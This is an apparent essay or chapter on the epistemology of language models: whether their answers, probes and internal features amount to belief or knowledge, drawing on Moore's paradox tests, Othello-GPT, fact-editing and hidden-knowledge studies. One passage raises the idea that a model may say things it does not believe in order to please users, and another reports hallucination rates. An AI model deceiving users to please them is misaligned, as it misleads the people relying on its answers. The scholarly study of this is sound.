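Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether models grasp this connection. They took 200 statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and gave each of them three endings: "but that's okay", "but I don't believe that" and "but it isn't". They then asked 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and several sizes of Qwen and Gemma, whether it made sense for a speaker, Robin, to say each one sincerely. Overall, the models accepted the "okay" version most often, the contradiction least often and Moore's version at a rate in between, as people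 do. (Haiku was an exception when it reasoned before answering.)

Rewording Moore's version did not make it more acceptable in any model family, so the models had not just memorised a bad sentence. But when Robin was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, acceptance of Moore's version rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning on and 40 with it off, while the "okay" version gained only 6 and 15 points. So most of the models were responding to whether Robin was asserting the first half or only reading it aloud.

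Zheng and colleagues then tested whether the models reached these judgements by reasoning about speakers. They described 12 situations, which differed in what was true, what evidence Robin had and what she believed. Each model rated how likely Robin was to say various sentences in each situation and, separately, how likely each situation was given what she had said. If a model had relied on its own idea of what speakers do, then given Moore's sentence, it would have rated as likely only situations where it had judged that Robin might say it.

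Most of the models didn't do this. In one situation, Robin has engineering evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Most of the Qwen and Gemma models, and Haiku, judged that she would call the skywalk unsafe and wouldn't say Moore's sentence. Yet when given Moore's sentence, they accepted this situation as a possible source of it. With reasoning on, the models in each family made this kind of error in 27% to 58% of the situations where they had ruled the sentence out, compared with 2% to 34% with reasoning off. Qwen and Haiku also mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, "not as a requirement on speakers".

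Some of the mismatch may be reasonable, because someone who hears an odd sentence has to look for the most likely explanation. The study also concerns how models judge Robin's assertions, so it doesn't show whether they believe their own. But it does weaken the inference from a model's answers to its beliefs. Robin's statement about the gate is evidence of what she believes because she normally says only what she believes. To treat a model's statements the same way, we need evidence that it follows this norm in its own statements, and its ability to recognise violations by others isn't enough. One could test this by getting a model to doubt *p* and checking whether it then stops asserting *p*.

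### Instrumental and worldly knowledge

One response to these doubts is that models have knowledge, but of a different kind from ours. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) attribute instrumental knowledge to a model if it responds successfully to a suitably wide range of prompts, with answers that are often roughly true and relevant. They contrast this with worldly knowledge, which people get by using a world model, a mental representation whose structure matches the causes and objects it represents. For example, someone who knows that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball can picture how the two objects would move.

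Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times which of two balancing tasks was easier, and it answered correctly every time. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. They suggest that the model may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were, which works only for common phrases. Ten trials of a 2023 model are weak evidence about current models, but they show how behaviour can count against a knowledge attribution, because no sensible set of beliefs about balancing objects would explain both results.

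Suppose a later model gets both questions right. It might have an internal model of how objects balance, or it might have learned more phrases. Under interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald state it, the model has the same belief in either case, as long as that belief explains its behaviour equally well. But someone who wants to know whether the model will also correctly answer a question about an egg and a brick needs to distinguish the two cases.

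Instrumental knowledge still involves more than knowing which words go together. On Yildirim and Paul's account, a model infers the task from the text, such as summarizing after "TL;DR", and predicts words accordingly. They suggest that a system might translate well this way while knowing very little about the physical world.

Kyle Mahowald and colleagues argued that language models acquire formal competence, command of a language's rules and regularities, but not functional competence, which includes knowledge of the physical and social worlds. Yildirim and Paul already thought that GPT-4's abilities went beyond formal competence, and the evidence from 2026 is much stronger. A model that proves VP ≠ VNP has done far more than follow the patterns of English, and recognising why Robin's worksheet makes a difference takes some grasp of a social situation. It would therefore be hard to argue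 now that models lack functional competence altogether, though neither achievement shows that a model understands how objects balance.

Yildirim and Paul argue that learning to predict words could also produce worldly knowledge. A model has too few weights to memorise its training text, they reason, so it has to compress the text by finding regularities, and one efficient way to predict descriptions of a process is to represent the process itself. They cite Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict moves from records of random but legal games of Othello. Researchers could read the entire board from its hidden states, and when they changed the represented board, the predicted moves changed to match.

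Yildirim and Paul warn that the Othello result may not carry over to ordinary language. Othello has only 64 squares, each with its own token, and the network trained on more than a million examples. In a study of colour words, the similarities between a model's internal representations had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the similarities people perceive between colours. Yildirim and Paul grant a model instrumental knowledge because of what it does, but their argument for worldly knowledge relies on experiments, including the Othello one, that examine its internal representations rather than its behaviour.

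### Maps, traffic lights and Burundi

In *LLMs don’t know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson deny that language models have even instrumental knowledge. "The map does not know the way home", they write, and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. People have the knowledge and use these tools to navigate and calculate. On their view, a language model is also a tool that performs our tasks rather than its own.

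Goddu and colleagues also deny that prediction can lead to an understanding of causes. Someone who sees coloured lights on a wall change from green to yellow to red and back to green can learn to predict the next colour without knowing that the lights come from a traffic light outside, or what would make them stop. They argue that people acquire the idea of a cause from their own and others' purposeful actions. They point out that psychologists normally use "instrumental knowledge" for what people and animals learn by acting and seeing what happens, as when a rat learns that pressing a lever brings food.

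The traffic-light argument is convincing for a system that has seen only the lights. But a language model's training text also includes repair manuals, laboratory reports and other accounts of what happened when people changed something. A model could learn from these that the lights on the wall would stop if someone cut the power to the traffic light. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model might write a program, see it fail, change it and get a reward when it works. This is much closer to what Goddu and colleagues mean by instrumental knowledge than predicting the next colour is.

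Being a tool doesn't obviously rule out knowledge either. A guide dog's trainers choose its tasks and its owner decides where to go, but the dog may still know the way to the station. Goddu and colleagues could reply that a dog, unlike a model, has needs and goals of its own. They would then have to explain why knowing a fact requires having goals. Kornblith's account of animals suggests one answer, since he thinks knowledge exists because it helps them meet their biological needs.

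Shanahan makes a different objection. He imagines Alice asking her friend Bob and a simple chatbot, BOT, which country is south of Rwanda. Both reply "Burundi", and Alice remarks that they both knew. But the network inside BOT only predicts how text will continue. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and Shanahan calls it a category mistake to confuse the two. For example, "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but it makes no sense to say that someone knows that twinkle twinkle little.

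Shanahan makes this charge only about the bare network. He says it makes sense to ask whether the whole chatbot has beliefs, but a simple one like BOT has none. It can't take part fully in the human practice of working out what is true, in which people can go and look, consult a book or argue with one another. He leaves open whether some other system built on a language model could have beliefs.

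The twinkle example shows that predicting words is different from knowing facts, but not that a network that predicts words can't also know facts. It might predict "Burundi" by representing where countries are. Shanahan anticipates this reply and answers that the network's internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of what it predicts. Pandey found attention heads that carried a signal that a statement was false, which is some evidence against this. But the signal might track what most writers treat as false rather than what is false. Also, BOT can only talk, whereas many chatbots now search the web and run programs to check their answers. By Shanahan's own standard, this makes it more reasonable to attribute beliefs to them than to BOT.

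Broersen accepts that chatbots have knowledge, but only in the loose sense in which a text contains knowledge. He denies that they use it to decide what to say, and argues that this is why they hallucinate. He also argues that more data and training won't solve the problem, because the core method of training language models can't connect their knowledge to what they say.

DeepSeek-R1's answer seems to fit this claim, since the model wrote that the capital was Canberra and then chose Sydney. But the error signal in Pandey's experiments did restrain Gemma-2-2B from agreeing with false claims, so what a model registers can affect what it says, though unreliably. A dispositionalist would instead say that the model in Broersen's cases has conflicting dispositions and is an in-between case of believing that Canberra is the capital.

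### A table with all the answers

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass a conversational test without any intelligence. Its programmers wrote down a sensible reply to everything anyone could say in a conversation of limited length, and the machine looks up each reply. Most philosophers agree that it wouldn't be intelligent, according to *Philosophers Challenge the Idea That AI Lacks True Understanding*. They take the example to support what Block called psychologism, the view that intelligence depends on how a system processes information as well as how it behaves.

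If that is right, behaviour can't guarantee that a system has beliefs or knowledge. It may still be good evidence, because nobody could build Block's machine. Even if only ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 made sense at each point, its table would need to cover 10^100 conversations of 100 tokens, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A language model with a few hundred billion weights that handles new conversations therefore can't be looking up a complete reply to each one.

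A model that answers common questions correctly could still be looking up the answers. *Philosophers Challenge the Idea That AI Lacks True Understanding* suggests that many of GPT-4's feats may come from such inflexible retrieval, since its training text probably included trillions of tokens. Testers can avoid this problem in arithmetic by using random sums. There are about 8 × 10^19 ways to choose two ten-digit numbers to add, so a model that gets a hundred random sums right without a calculator can't have memorised all the answers.

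That approach doesn't work for the capital of Australia, which nobody can calculate. People have to remember it too, so a model's retrieving "Canberra" from memory isn't evidence that it doesn't know. The test is whether the model can do more with the fact than repeat it.

### Beyond one right answer

Rewording a question is the simplest further test. A tester can improve on it by following Zheng and colleagues, who changed the wording while keeping the meaning, then kept the wording and changed the situation. For example, the tester can ask a model for Australia's capital in several ways, then ask again after explaining that the question is about a novel in which the government has moved to Perth. A model that always says "Canberra" will pass the first part but fail the second.

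Fierro and colleagues' platypus questions tested entailment, or whether a model also accepts what follows from *p*. But most interesting consequences depend on other facts as well. If a conclusion needs five facts and a model has a 95% chance of getting each one right independently, it will get all five right only 77% of the time. Testers need to check whether the model knows the other four facts before treating a wrong conclusion as evidence that it doesn't know *p*.

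Another test is whether a model keeps its answer when a prompt is misleading. Someone who knows that Canberra is Australia's capital shouldn't give way just because another person insists it's Sydney. But they should reconsider if a reliable newspaper reports that the government has moved, and so should a model, since its training may have ended months earlier. A good test therefore uses both kinds of prompt and checks whether the model keeps its answer under pressure but reconsiders it when given evidence.

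Calibration concerns a model's confidence. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. To measure this, testers sort answers into groups by confidence, and take the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

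Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 with 60% confidence, of which 58 are right. Its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.11. A model can have a low calibration error without knowing much. For example, a model that guesses at random on true-or-false questions and always reports 50% confidence is almost perfectly calibrated.

Finally, testers can see whether a model abstains when it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. It calls this share the hallucination rate. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort,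 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

These differences matter to anyone relying on an answer. Suppose two models each answer 100 of 200 questions correctly, one with a rate of 59% and the other with a rate of 4%. Of the other 100 questions, the first model answers 59 wrongly, so 63% of the answers it gives are right. The second answers only 4 wrongly, so 96% of its answers are right. If one guess in ten is correct, the first model must have guessed about 66 times to get 59 wrong, and about 7 of its 100 correct answers were lucky. For the second model, the expected number is less than one.

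A high rate still doesn't show that a model lacks the facts it gets right. Radford's quiz contestant, Albert, thought he was guessing about dates that he had learned. A model can get a low rate by declining every question, so a low rate means little unless one also knows how many questions the model answers correctly. Developers can also lower the rate by training a model to decline more often, without teaching it any new facts. When a model declines, it may have nothing that favours one answer over another, or it may have the right answer but too little confidence to give it. Testers can begin to tell these cases apart by requiring a best guess and checking how often it is right.

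## What must an internal state do to count as knowledge?

Suppose a model declines to name Australia's capital, but a probe can read "Canberra" from its hidden states. That isn't enough to show that the model takes Canberra to be the capital, because the probe may work out an answer that the model never computes. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the problem with Othello-GPT, the small network trained on records of games. Probes read the board from its hidden states with an error rate of 1.7%. But the hidden states might have held only the list of moves so far, and a powerful enough probe could have learned the rules of Othello during its own training and used them to reconstruct the board from that list.

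The usual measure of information doesn't distinguish these two possibilities. If R is an internal state and z is some feature, the information that R carries about z is

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R),

where H(z) is the average uncertainty about z and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R. A square that is equally likely to be black or white has an uncertainty of one bit. The list of moves settles its colour, so the list carries the whole bit, just as a drawing of the board would. By the same measure, a prompt that contains a logic puzzle carries full information about the solution, even if the model can't solve it.

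### From information to representation

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, therefore adds conditions about use. On this account, an internal state R of a system represents a feature z if

1. R carries information about z;
2. the system can exploit that information, by adjusting its z-related behaviour to fit it;
3. exploiting the information enables robust behaviour, which survives small changes in the circumstances; and
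4. R plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

A paper map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets and about the ink the factory had in stock. A driver navigating with the map uses only the information about streets, so the map represents streets and not ink. Representation doesn't require successful use. A driver who always lines the map up the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but it would be odd to say that this driver has no map. Similarly, a model's wrong answer doesn't show that it has no representation of the right one.

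The main rival explanation is that a model looks up stored answers, as Block's imaginary machine does. Researchers can test this with inputs absent from the model's training data. Othello-GPT was retrained on records that left out a quarter of the tree of possible games. On the full range of games, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the original network.

In Yetman's other example, researchers showed GPT-3 sixty colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time, against 13% when the researchers matched codes with names at random. They then shifted all the codes systematically, so that each colour had an unfamiliar code but the distances between colours stayed the same. GPT-3 did about as well (36%), so it was probably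 not recalling pairs of codes and names from its training text.

Some critics reply that models retrieve stored answers approximately. A translation program might store the French word *chaton* under the letter pairs in "kitten". Given "kitty" for the first time, it would also produce *chaton*, because "kitty" and "kitten" share three pairs. Yetman answers that such a program still represents patterns of letters. That is a fair defence of representation in general, but a program that represents only spellings doesn't represent cats. Similarly, a model that guesses birthplaces from surnames may represent a person's surname well without representing where the person was born. Yetman deliberately leaves open what language models represent.

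### Five conditions on mental representation

Goldstein and Levinstein test models against five conditions taken from established theories of how mental states get their content. The first two, much like Yetman's, require a state to carry information and to help cause behaviour. The experiment that altered Othello-GPT's represented board confirmed that the representation helps cause the network's moves. But Yetman reports that late in a game, the network often computes its next move before the board, probably because nearly every empty square is legal by then. So a network may use a state in some situations but not others.

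The third condition, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is that representations must interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Some evidence comes from a small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 because the count starts again after 12. At first it got its training examples right and new examples wrong, which suggests that it had memorised answers. After 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method, which amounts to placing the numbers on a circle and adding there, and it then discarded the memorised answers. But arithmetic is far from everyday reasoning, and Goldstein and Levinstein also mention failures. For example, Othello-GPT may choose its moves partly by thousands of narrow rules.

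The fourth condition is that representations should be structured like what they represent, as a map is. When researchers projected Llama 2's hidden states for place names onto two directions, the points closely matched real geography. But different things can have the same structure. A family tree and a company's reporting chart can have the same shape, so structure alone can't determine what a state represents.

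The fifth condition is that selection must have favoured the state for what it tracks. For example, toads have brain states that fire at small, dark, moving objects, and these states were selected because they helped toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough to natural selection to meet this condition, because it keeps whatever weights reduce prediction error. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the error.

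It is less clear what training selects *for*. Pretraining rewards a state for helping to predict text. That could mean the state's function is to register what people write, in which case a model that repeats a popular myth hasn't misrepresented anything, because people do write it. If the state's function is instead to register how things are, the model has made a mistake. Goldstein and Levinstein argue, as Yildirim and Paul do, that representing the world can help a model predict text. That is plausible where writers are mostly right, but where they are mostly wrong, a state that tracked the world would predict their text worse than one that tracked their opinions.

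Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models have robust internal representations. They admit that the conditions for having them come in degrees and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of them. But nearly every theory of belief also requires dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these inconclusive. Coding agents provide some evidence of such dispositions when they divide a task into parts, write and test programs, and change their plans when something fails. On the other hand, users set the agents' goals, sessions begin without memories of earlier ones, and a slight change in a prompt can alter a model's behaviour considerably.

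They regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, and consider two replies. One is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so an agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem the same model wrote yesterday. The other is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied behaviour, and that models sometimes say things they don't believe. The second reply is hard to test by questioning alone, because a model that wants to please might give almost any answer, whatever it believes. For a single fact, researchers can ask a narrower question: whether the same internal state guides the model's answers across many prompts.

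### From concepts to propositions

Someone can have the concept of a bridge without knowing anything in particular about any bridge. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three tiers of understanding that a model might have:

- Conceptual understanding requires a feature, a direction in the model's hidden states, that unifies many ways of encountering the same thing.
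- State-of-the-world understanding requires connections between features that reflect facts, such as a link between Michael Jordan and being a basketball player.
- Principled understanding requires a compact mechanism that connects many facts, so that the model no longer has to memorise each one.

Their main example of the first tier is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. Its strongest responses are specific to that bridge. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

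This shows that the feature affects what the model says, but a feature for a bridge has no truth value. Propositional knowledge belongs to the second tier, since what one knows must be something that can be true. It doesn't seem to require the third, because people know that Canberra is the capital by remembering it, and no principle explains why it is. Beckmann and Queloz also stress that all these mechanisms coexist with cruder ones, such as recall of word sequences. We therefore have to ask which mechanism produced a particular answer, as well as what the model is capable of.

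In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers argues that researchers should try to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that something is so or wanting it to be so. He proposes thought logging as a central challenge, which means building a tool that records a system's attitudes over time. An entry might be "believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, with 97% confidence".

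A list of active features falls well short of such a log. It doesn't show how concepts combine, so it can't distinguish "Brutus killed Caesar" from "Caesar killed Brutus", which involve the same concepts. It also doesn't show the model's attitude to a proposition. A model can process the proposition that Sydney is the capital because the model believes it, because a user believes it, or because the model is writing a story in which it is true.

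*Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* examines prompts such as one in which Anna believes that a cup is blue although it is really red. It finds that models use the same kind of internal slot for the colour Anna believes the cup to be and for its real colour, and that a separate mechanism, at the position of the question, selects which one to report. When the researchers swapped the slot's contents between questions about belief and questions about reality, the models' answers moved 87% to 95% of the way towards the swapped-in value, depending on the model, against a baseline of 3%. So a probe that finds "blue" in the slot has not shown that the model takes the cup to be blue. The experiment concerns facts stated in the prompt, and models may handle facts stored in their weights differently.

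### Four standards for belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out what an internal state must do, beyond representing something, to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein look for a state with which the model in effect labels a sentence true or false, or gives it a degree of confidence, and then uses that label in choosing its output. A candidate state should meet four standards, each to a reasonable degree.

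The first requirement is accuracy. The tags should mostly be right on questions where the model ought to be right, because otherwise they wouldn't help to explain the model's success. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter starts by assuming that the speaker is right about whether it is raining, but doesn't assume the same about monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, since a model with misleading training data could be reasonable and wrong. They chose accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains success.

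The second standard is coherence. If the tag expresses a probability, it should roughly obey rules such as

P(A) + P(not A) = 1 and P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

To count as knowledge, an internal state should be coherent. If it gives a probability of 0.9 to "Canberra is the capital", it should give about 0.1 to "Canberra is not the capital". It should also give about the same probability to different wordings of the same claim. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's confidence that it is even and its confidence that it is odd should still add up to 1.

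The third is uniformity, meaning the same method of reading the tag should work for cities, numbers and every other subject. The fourth is use, meaning the tag must guide the model's output. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that accuracy and coherence can't identify belief even together, because other properties of sentences meet both. For example, "true" and "true and easy to check online" may pick out the same sentences on the questions that researchers can test.

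Uniformity is the most doubtful requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein justify it partly by its usefulness to researchers, who want one measurement that works in every domain. But a system could store its beliefs about numbers and its beliefs about cities in different ways and use both well. Its beliefs would then be harder to find, but the lack of uniformity would not show that it had none.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four standards, using simple probes on hidden states and individual attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy. The models' behaviour changed reliably when their hidden states were pushed along the directions the probes found, which is evidence of use. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects, which supports uniformity. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude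 that models can have beliefs on some accounts, including minimal functionalism, which requires only that a state play the basic role of a belief.

Their results are among the best evidence so far that models have belief-like states, but they leave a gap in the evidence that models use those states. Pushing a state in some direction shows that it *can* change the output, and the Golden Gate experiment did this at ten times the feature's normal maximum. To show that a model normally relies on a state, researchers also need to remove it and see what the model can no longer do. When Pandey switched off the attention heads that signalled errors, Gemma-2-2B agreed with far more false claims. But as Yetman notes, removing a state that a model relies on may not change its behaviour, because a second mechanism may do the same job.

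### Tacit knowledge

The standards for belief presuppose a signal that marks statements as true. Budding sets a less demanding standard, tacit knowledge, which the philosopher Martin Davies described in 1990. It lies between explicit knowledge of a rule and mere conformity to it. A program has explicit knowledge if it looks up the entry "Paris is the capital of France" in a database and answers accordingly. A system merely conforms to a rule if its behaviour fits the rule. An image classifier that tells cats from dogs might conform equally well to a rule about ears and a rule about pupils, so its correct answers don't show which one it uses. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if the rule isn't written down anywhere in it but describes a structure that causes its behaviour.

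Budding explains Davies's three constraints with a toy network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin":

1. *Semantic description.* The network's inputs and outputs must mean something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
2. *Causal systematicity.* Inputs that concern the same fact must share a causal process. One component should lead from all the sentences about the Eiffel Tower to "Paris", and another from all those about the Brandenburg Gate to "Berlin".
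3. *Syntactic structure.* Inputs about the same thing must share some property that makes the network send them to the right component.

A network that memorised every sentence separately could give all the same answers, but it would fail the second constraint. The two networks respond differently to interventions. Altering the shared component changes every answer about the Eiffel Tower, whereas altering one memorised sentence changes only the answer to that sentence. This difference gives Davies a reply to W. V. Quine, who objected that behaviour fits many sets of rules and asked what could make one of them the set that actually guides a speaker.

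Davies thought that neural networks fail the third constraint. They represent a word by a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern depends on the context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs slightly from the one in "a cup of coffee". Because inputs about coffee share no single property, nothing guarantees that they all reach the same component. Davies concluded that the network isn't causally systematic and so has no tacit knowledge.

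Budding accepts the first two constraints but weakens the third. She argues that inputs don't need to share an identical property if the network places those with similar meanings close together. Language models turn words into embeddings, lists of numbers that are more alike for words with more similar meanings. Nearby embeddings can lead the network to process those words in the same way, which is enough to fill the role Davies gave to a shared property.

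Her reply is convincing overall, but it overstates what the embedding layer does. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that a token's initial embedding carries no information about the words around it. "Coffee" starts out with the same embedding in both phrases, though some models add information about its position. So for repeated words, a language model already has the identical property that Davies demanded. The weaker constraint is needed when different words refer to the same thing, as when someone calls the Eiffel Tower "the Iron Lady". The initial embeddings of "iron" and "lady" don't identify a tower in Paris, so later layers have to connect the two descriptions.

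Sentences with opposite meanings, such as "Canberra is the capital" and "Canberra is not the capital", may also be close together, so closeness isn't enough by itself either. The case for tacit knowledge therefore depends on whether inputs about the same fact share a causal process. Budding's evidence that they do comes from experiments that edit facts inside a model.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

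Budding's main evidence comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), in which Meng, Bau and colleagues edited individual facts in a language model. They first used causal tracing, the scramble-and-restore method that Saynova and colleagues later used to separate recalled facts from guesses. The results pointed to the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, and particularly to the part of each layer that transforms every position separately.

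They then treated one of these components as a memory. Its weights form a matrix W, which turns a key k (a list of numbers that stands for the subject) into a value v (a list that stands for what the model has stored about it), so that Wk = v. To make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, they found a new value v\* that led the model to answer "Rome" and changed the weights to

W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*) uᵀ,

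where k\* is the key for the Eiffel Tower. They chose u so that uᵀk\* = 1, which means that W_new k\* = v\*. They also made uᵀk as small as they could on average for other keys, so that the edit would disturb other facts as little as possible.

After such edits, the new answer was more probable than the old one in almost every case for the edited sentence, and in about 96% of cases for rewordings. For similar subjects, such as other landmarks in Paris, the true answer was more probable than the inserted one in about 75% of cases, compared with 78% before editing. So one edit carried over to rewordings it hadn't targeted and had little effect on similar subjects, as causal systematicity predicts. The measure is lenient, though, because the new answer can become more probable than the old one without becoming the word the model produces.

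Budding calls this preliminary evidence that some models have tacit knowledge, but names several weaknesses. The edits don't always generalise, and they can alter unrelated facts because one component often helps to process several. A fact may also be spread over several layers, in which case no single edit captures all of it. The experiments also used early models, although she thinks it reasonable to expect that later ones have tacit knowledge too.

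*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) raised the most serious problem. Hase and colleagues repeated the edits at different layers and found that many worked just as well far from where causal tracing had located the fact. How strongly tracing pointed to a layer barely predicted how well an edit there would succeed. Budding takes this to mean that tracing may not reliably find the shared component. The result also raises a doubt about what a successful edit proves, because an edit might add a new signal that overrides the stored fact, wherever that fact is. The edits still show that the model processes different wordings in a common way from the edited layer onwards, but they don't show that the original fact was stored in that layer.

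Rewordings are also an easier test than consequences. If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, it would be in Italy, and a visitor from Paris would have to cross a border to see it. Cohen and colleagues tested such consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2024), using 5,000 edits with questions about facts that each edit should change and facts that it should not. Methods that changed the weights often failed to update the implied facts. A simpler method, which only put the new fact in the prompt, did better overall.

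An edited fact therefore passes the test of use but does poorly on coherence and on Fodor's requirement of ordinary reasoning. This doesn't show that the model's original facts do equally poorly. Pretraining may have strengthened "in Paris", "in France" and "near the Seine" separately, from thousands of sentences, in which case an edit to one would leave the others unchanged. The model's original beliefs about the tower might then be coherent only because its training text was, not because it derives one from another. The success of the prompts suggests that models can draw many of a new fact's consequences when the fact is in the prompt. The edits cast doubt on whether models can reason in the same way with a fact stored in their weights.

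### Recognising a name

A model also needs some way to tell whether it has a fact to retrieve. Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in Google's Gemma 2 models. They collected names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into features, and found some features that responded to known names and others that responded to unknown ones. The same features distinguished known from unknown names across all four types.

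The features also affected behaviour. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the chat version of the model refuse to answer questions about people it could normally describe. Strengthening the "known" feature made it more likely to answer questions about unfamiliar names with made-up information. The researchers had found these features in the model before it was trained as a chatbot, so that training probably used a signal that already existed.

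In the 2025 study in which they replaced Texas with California, Anthropic's researchers found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline to answer are active by default. A famous name such as Michael Jordan activates "known" features that suppress them, so the model answers. An unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, leaves the default features active. When the researchers activated the "known" features for Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

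The mechanism also fails without any intervention. When the researchers asked the model to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, it recognised his name and gave the title of a well-known paper that he hadn't written. This is roughly the reverse of Radford's case of the quiz contestant, who had learned the dates but felt that he was guessing.

These experiments provide good evidence of information and use, and the features' responses to players, films, cities and songs provide some evidence of uniformity. But the features represent something like "this name is familiar", which concerns the model's own memory, rather than which sport Jordan played. Finding an active "known" feature makes it more likely that the model has stored facts about a person, but the Karpathy case shows that the model may still lack the particular fact someone asked for.

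### An edit that happens to be true

These experiments test whether a model has representations or belief-like states, but not whether those states are true, or true only by luck. Meng and colleagues' edits show that these questions are separate. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome has a state that causes its answers and carries over to new wordings, much as its earlier state did. Under Davies's constraints, the two states are equally good candidates for tacit knowledge, but nobody can know that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, because that is false. Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge supports attributing anything stronger.

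An edit can also insert true information. Suppose a researcher picks a painter's birth date at random, edits it into a model, and happens to be right. A second researcher finds the same date in a parish register and makes the same edit to another copy of the model. The two copies have identical weights, so no test of the models can tell them apart. If either copy knows when the painter was born, it is the second, and the evidence for that is how each researcher got the date.

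## Do models know more internally than their answers show?

A model can answer a question wrongly while a probe reads the right answer from its hidden states. Someone who grounds knowledge in behaviour would say the model doesn't know the answer, while someone who grounds it in internal states might say it does. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one probe to read the correct option from a model's hidden states and another to read the option the model would choose. The probe for the correct option consistently got more questions right than the model did, and the probe for the model's choice was often more than 90% accurate. So the hidden states carried information about both options, including when they differed.

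Researchers often describe such results by saying that models know more than they show. They call this hidden knowledge, meaning correct information that can be recovered from a model's hidden states but doesn't appear in its answers. To show that a model has hidden knowledge, they need to measure its hidden states and its outputs on the same scale. A single answer is a poor measure of the outputs, because the model might answer differently if asked again, or might have given the right answer almost as much probability as the wrong one it produced.

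### Counting pairs of answers

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a scale that works for both. They take a question, collect right and wrong answers to it, and give each answer a score. The model's knowledge of the answer, according to that way of scoring, is

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

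The right answers include different phrasings of the same fact. A score is external if it uses only the probabilities the model assigns to words, and internal if it uses hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that we score two phrasings of the right answer and three wrong answers to the question about Australia's capital:

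| Answer | Probability that the model produces it | Probability that the model judges it correct | Probe's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra (right) | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| The city of Canberra (right) | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Perth | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The two correct answers and three wrong ones make 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. If we score answers by how likely the model is to produce them, "Canberra" scores higher than "Melbourne" and "Perth" but lower than "Sydney", and "The city of Canberra" scores lower than all three wrong answers, so K = 2/6. If we show the model each answer and ask whether it is correct, its judgements put five of the six pairs in the right order, while the probe puts all six in the right order.

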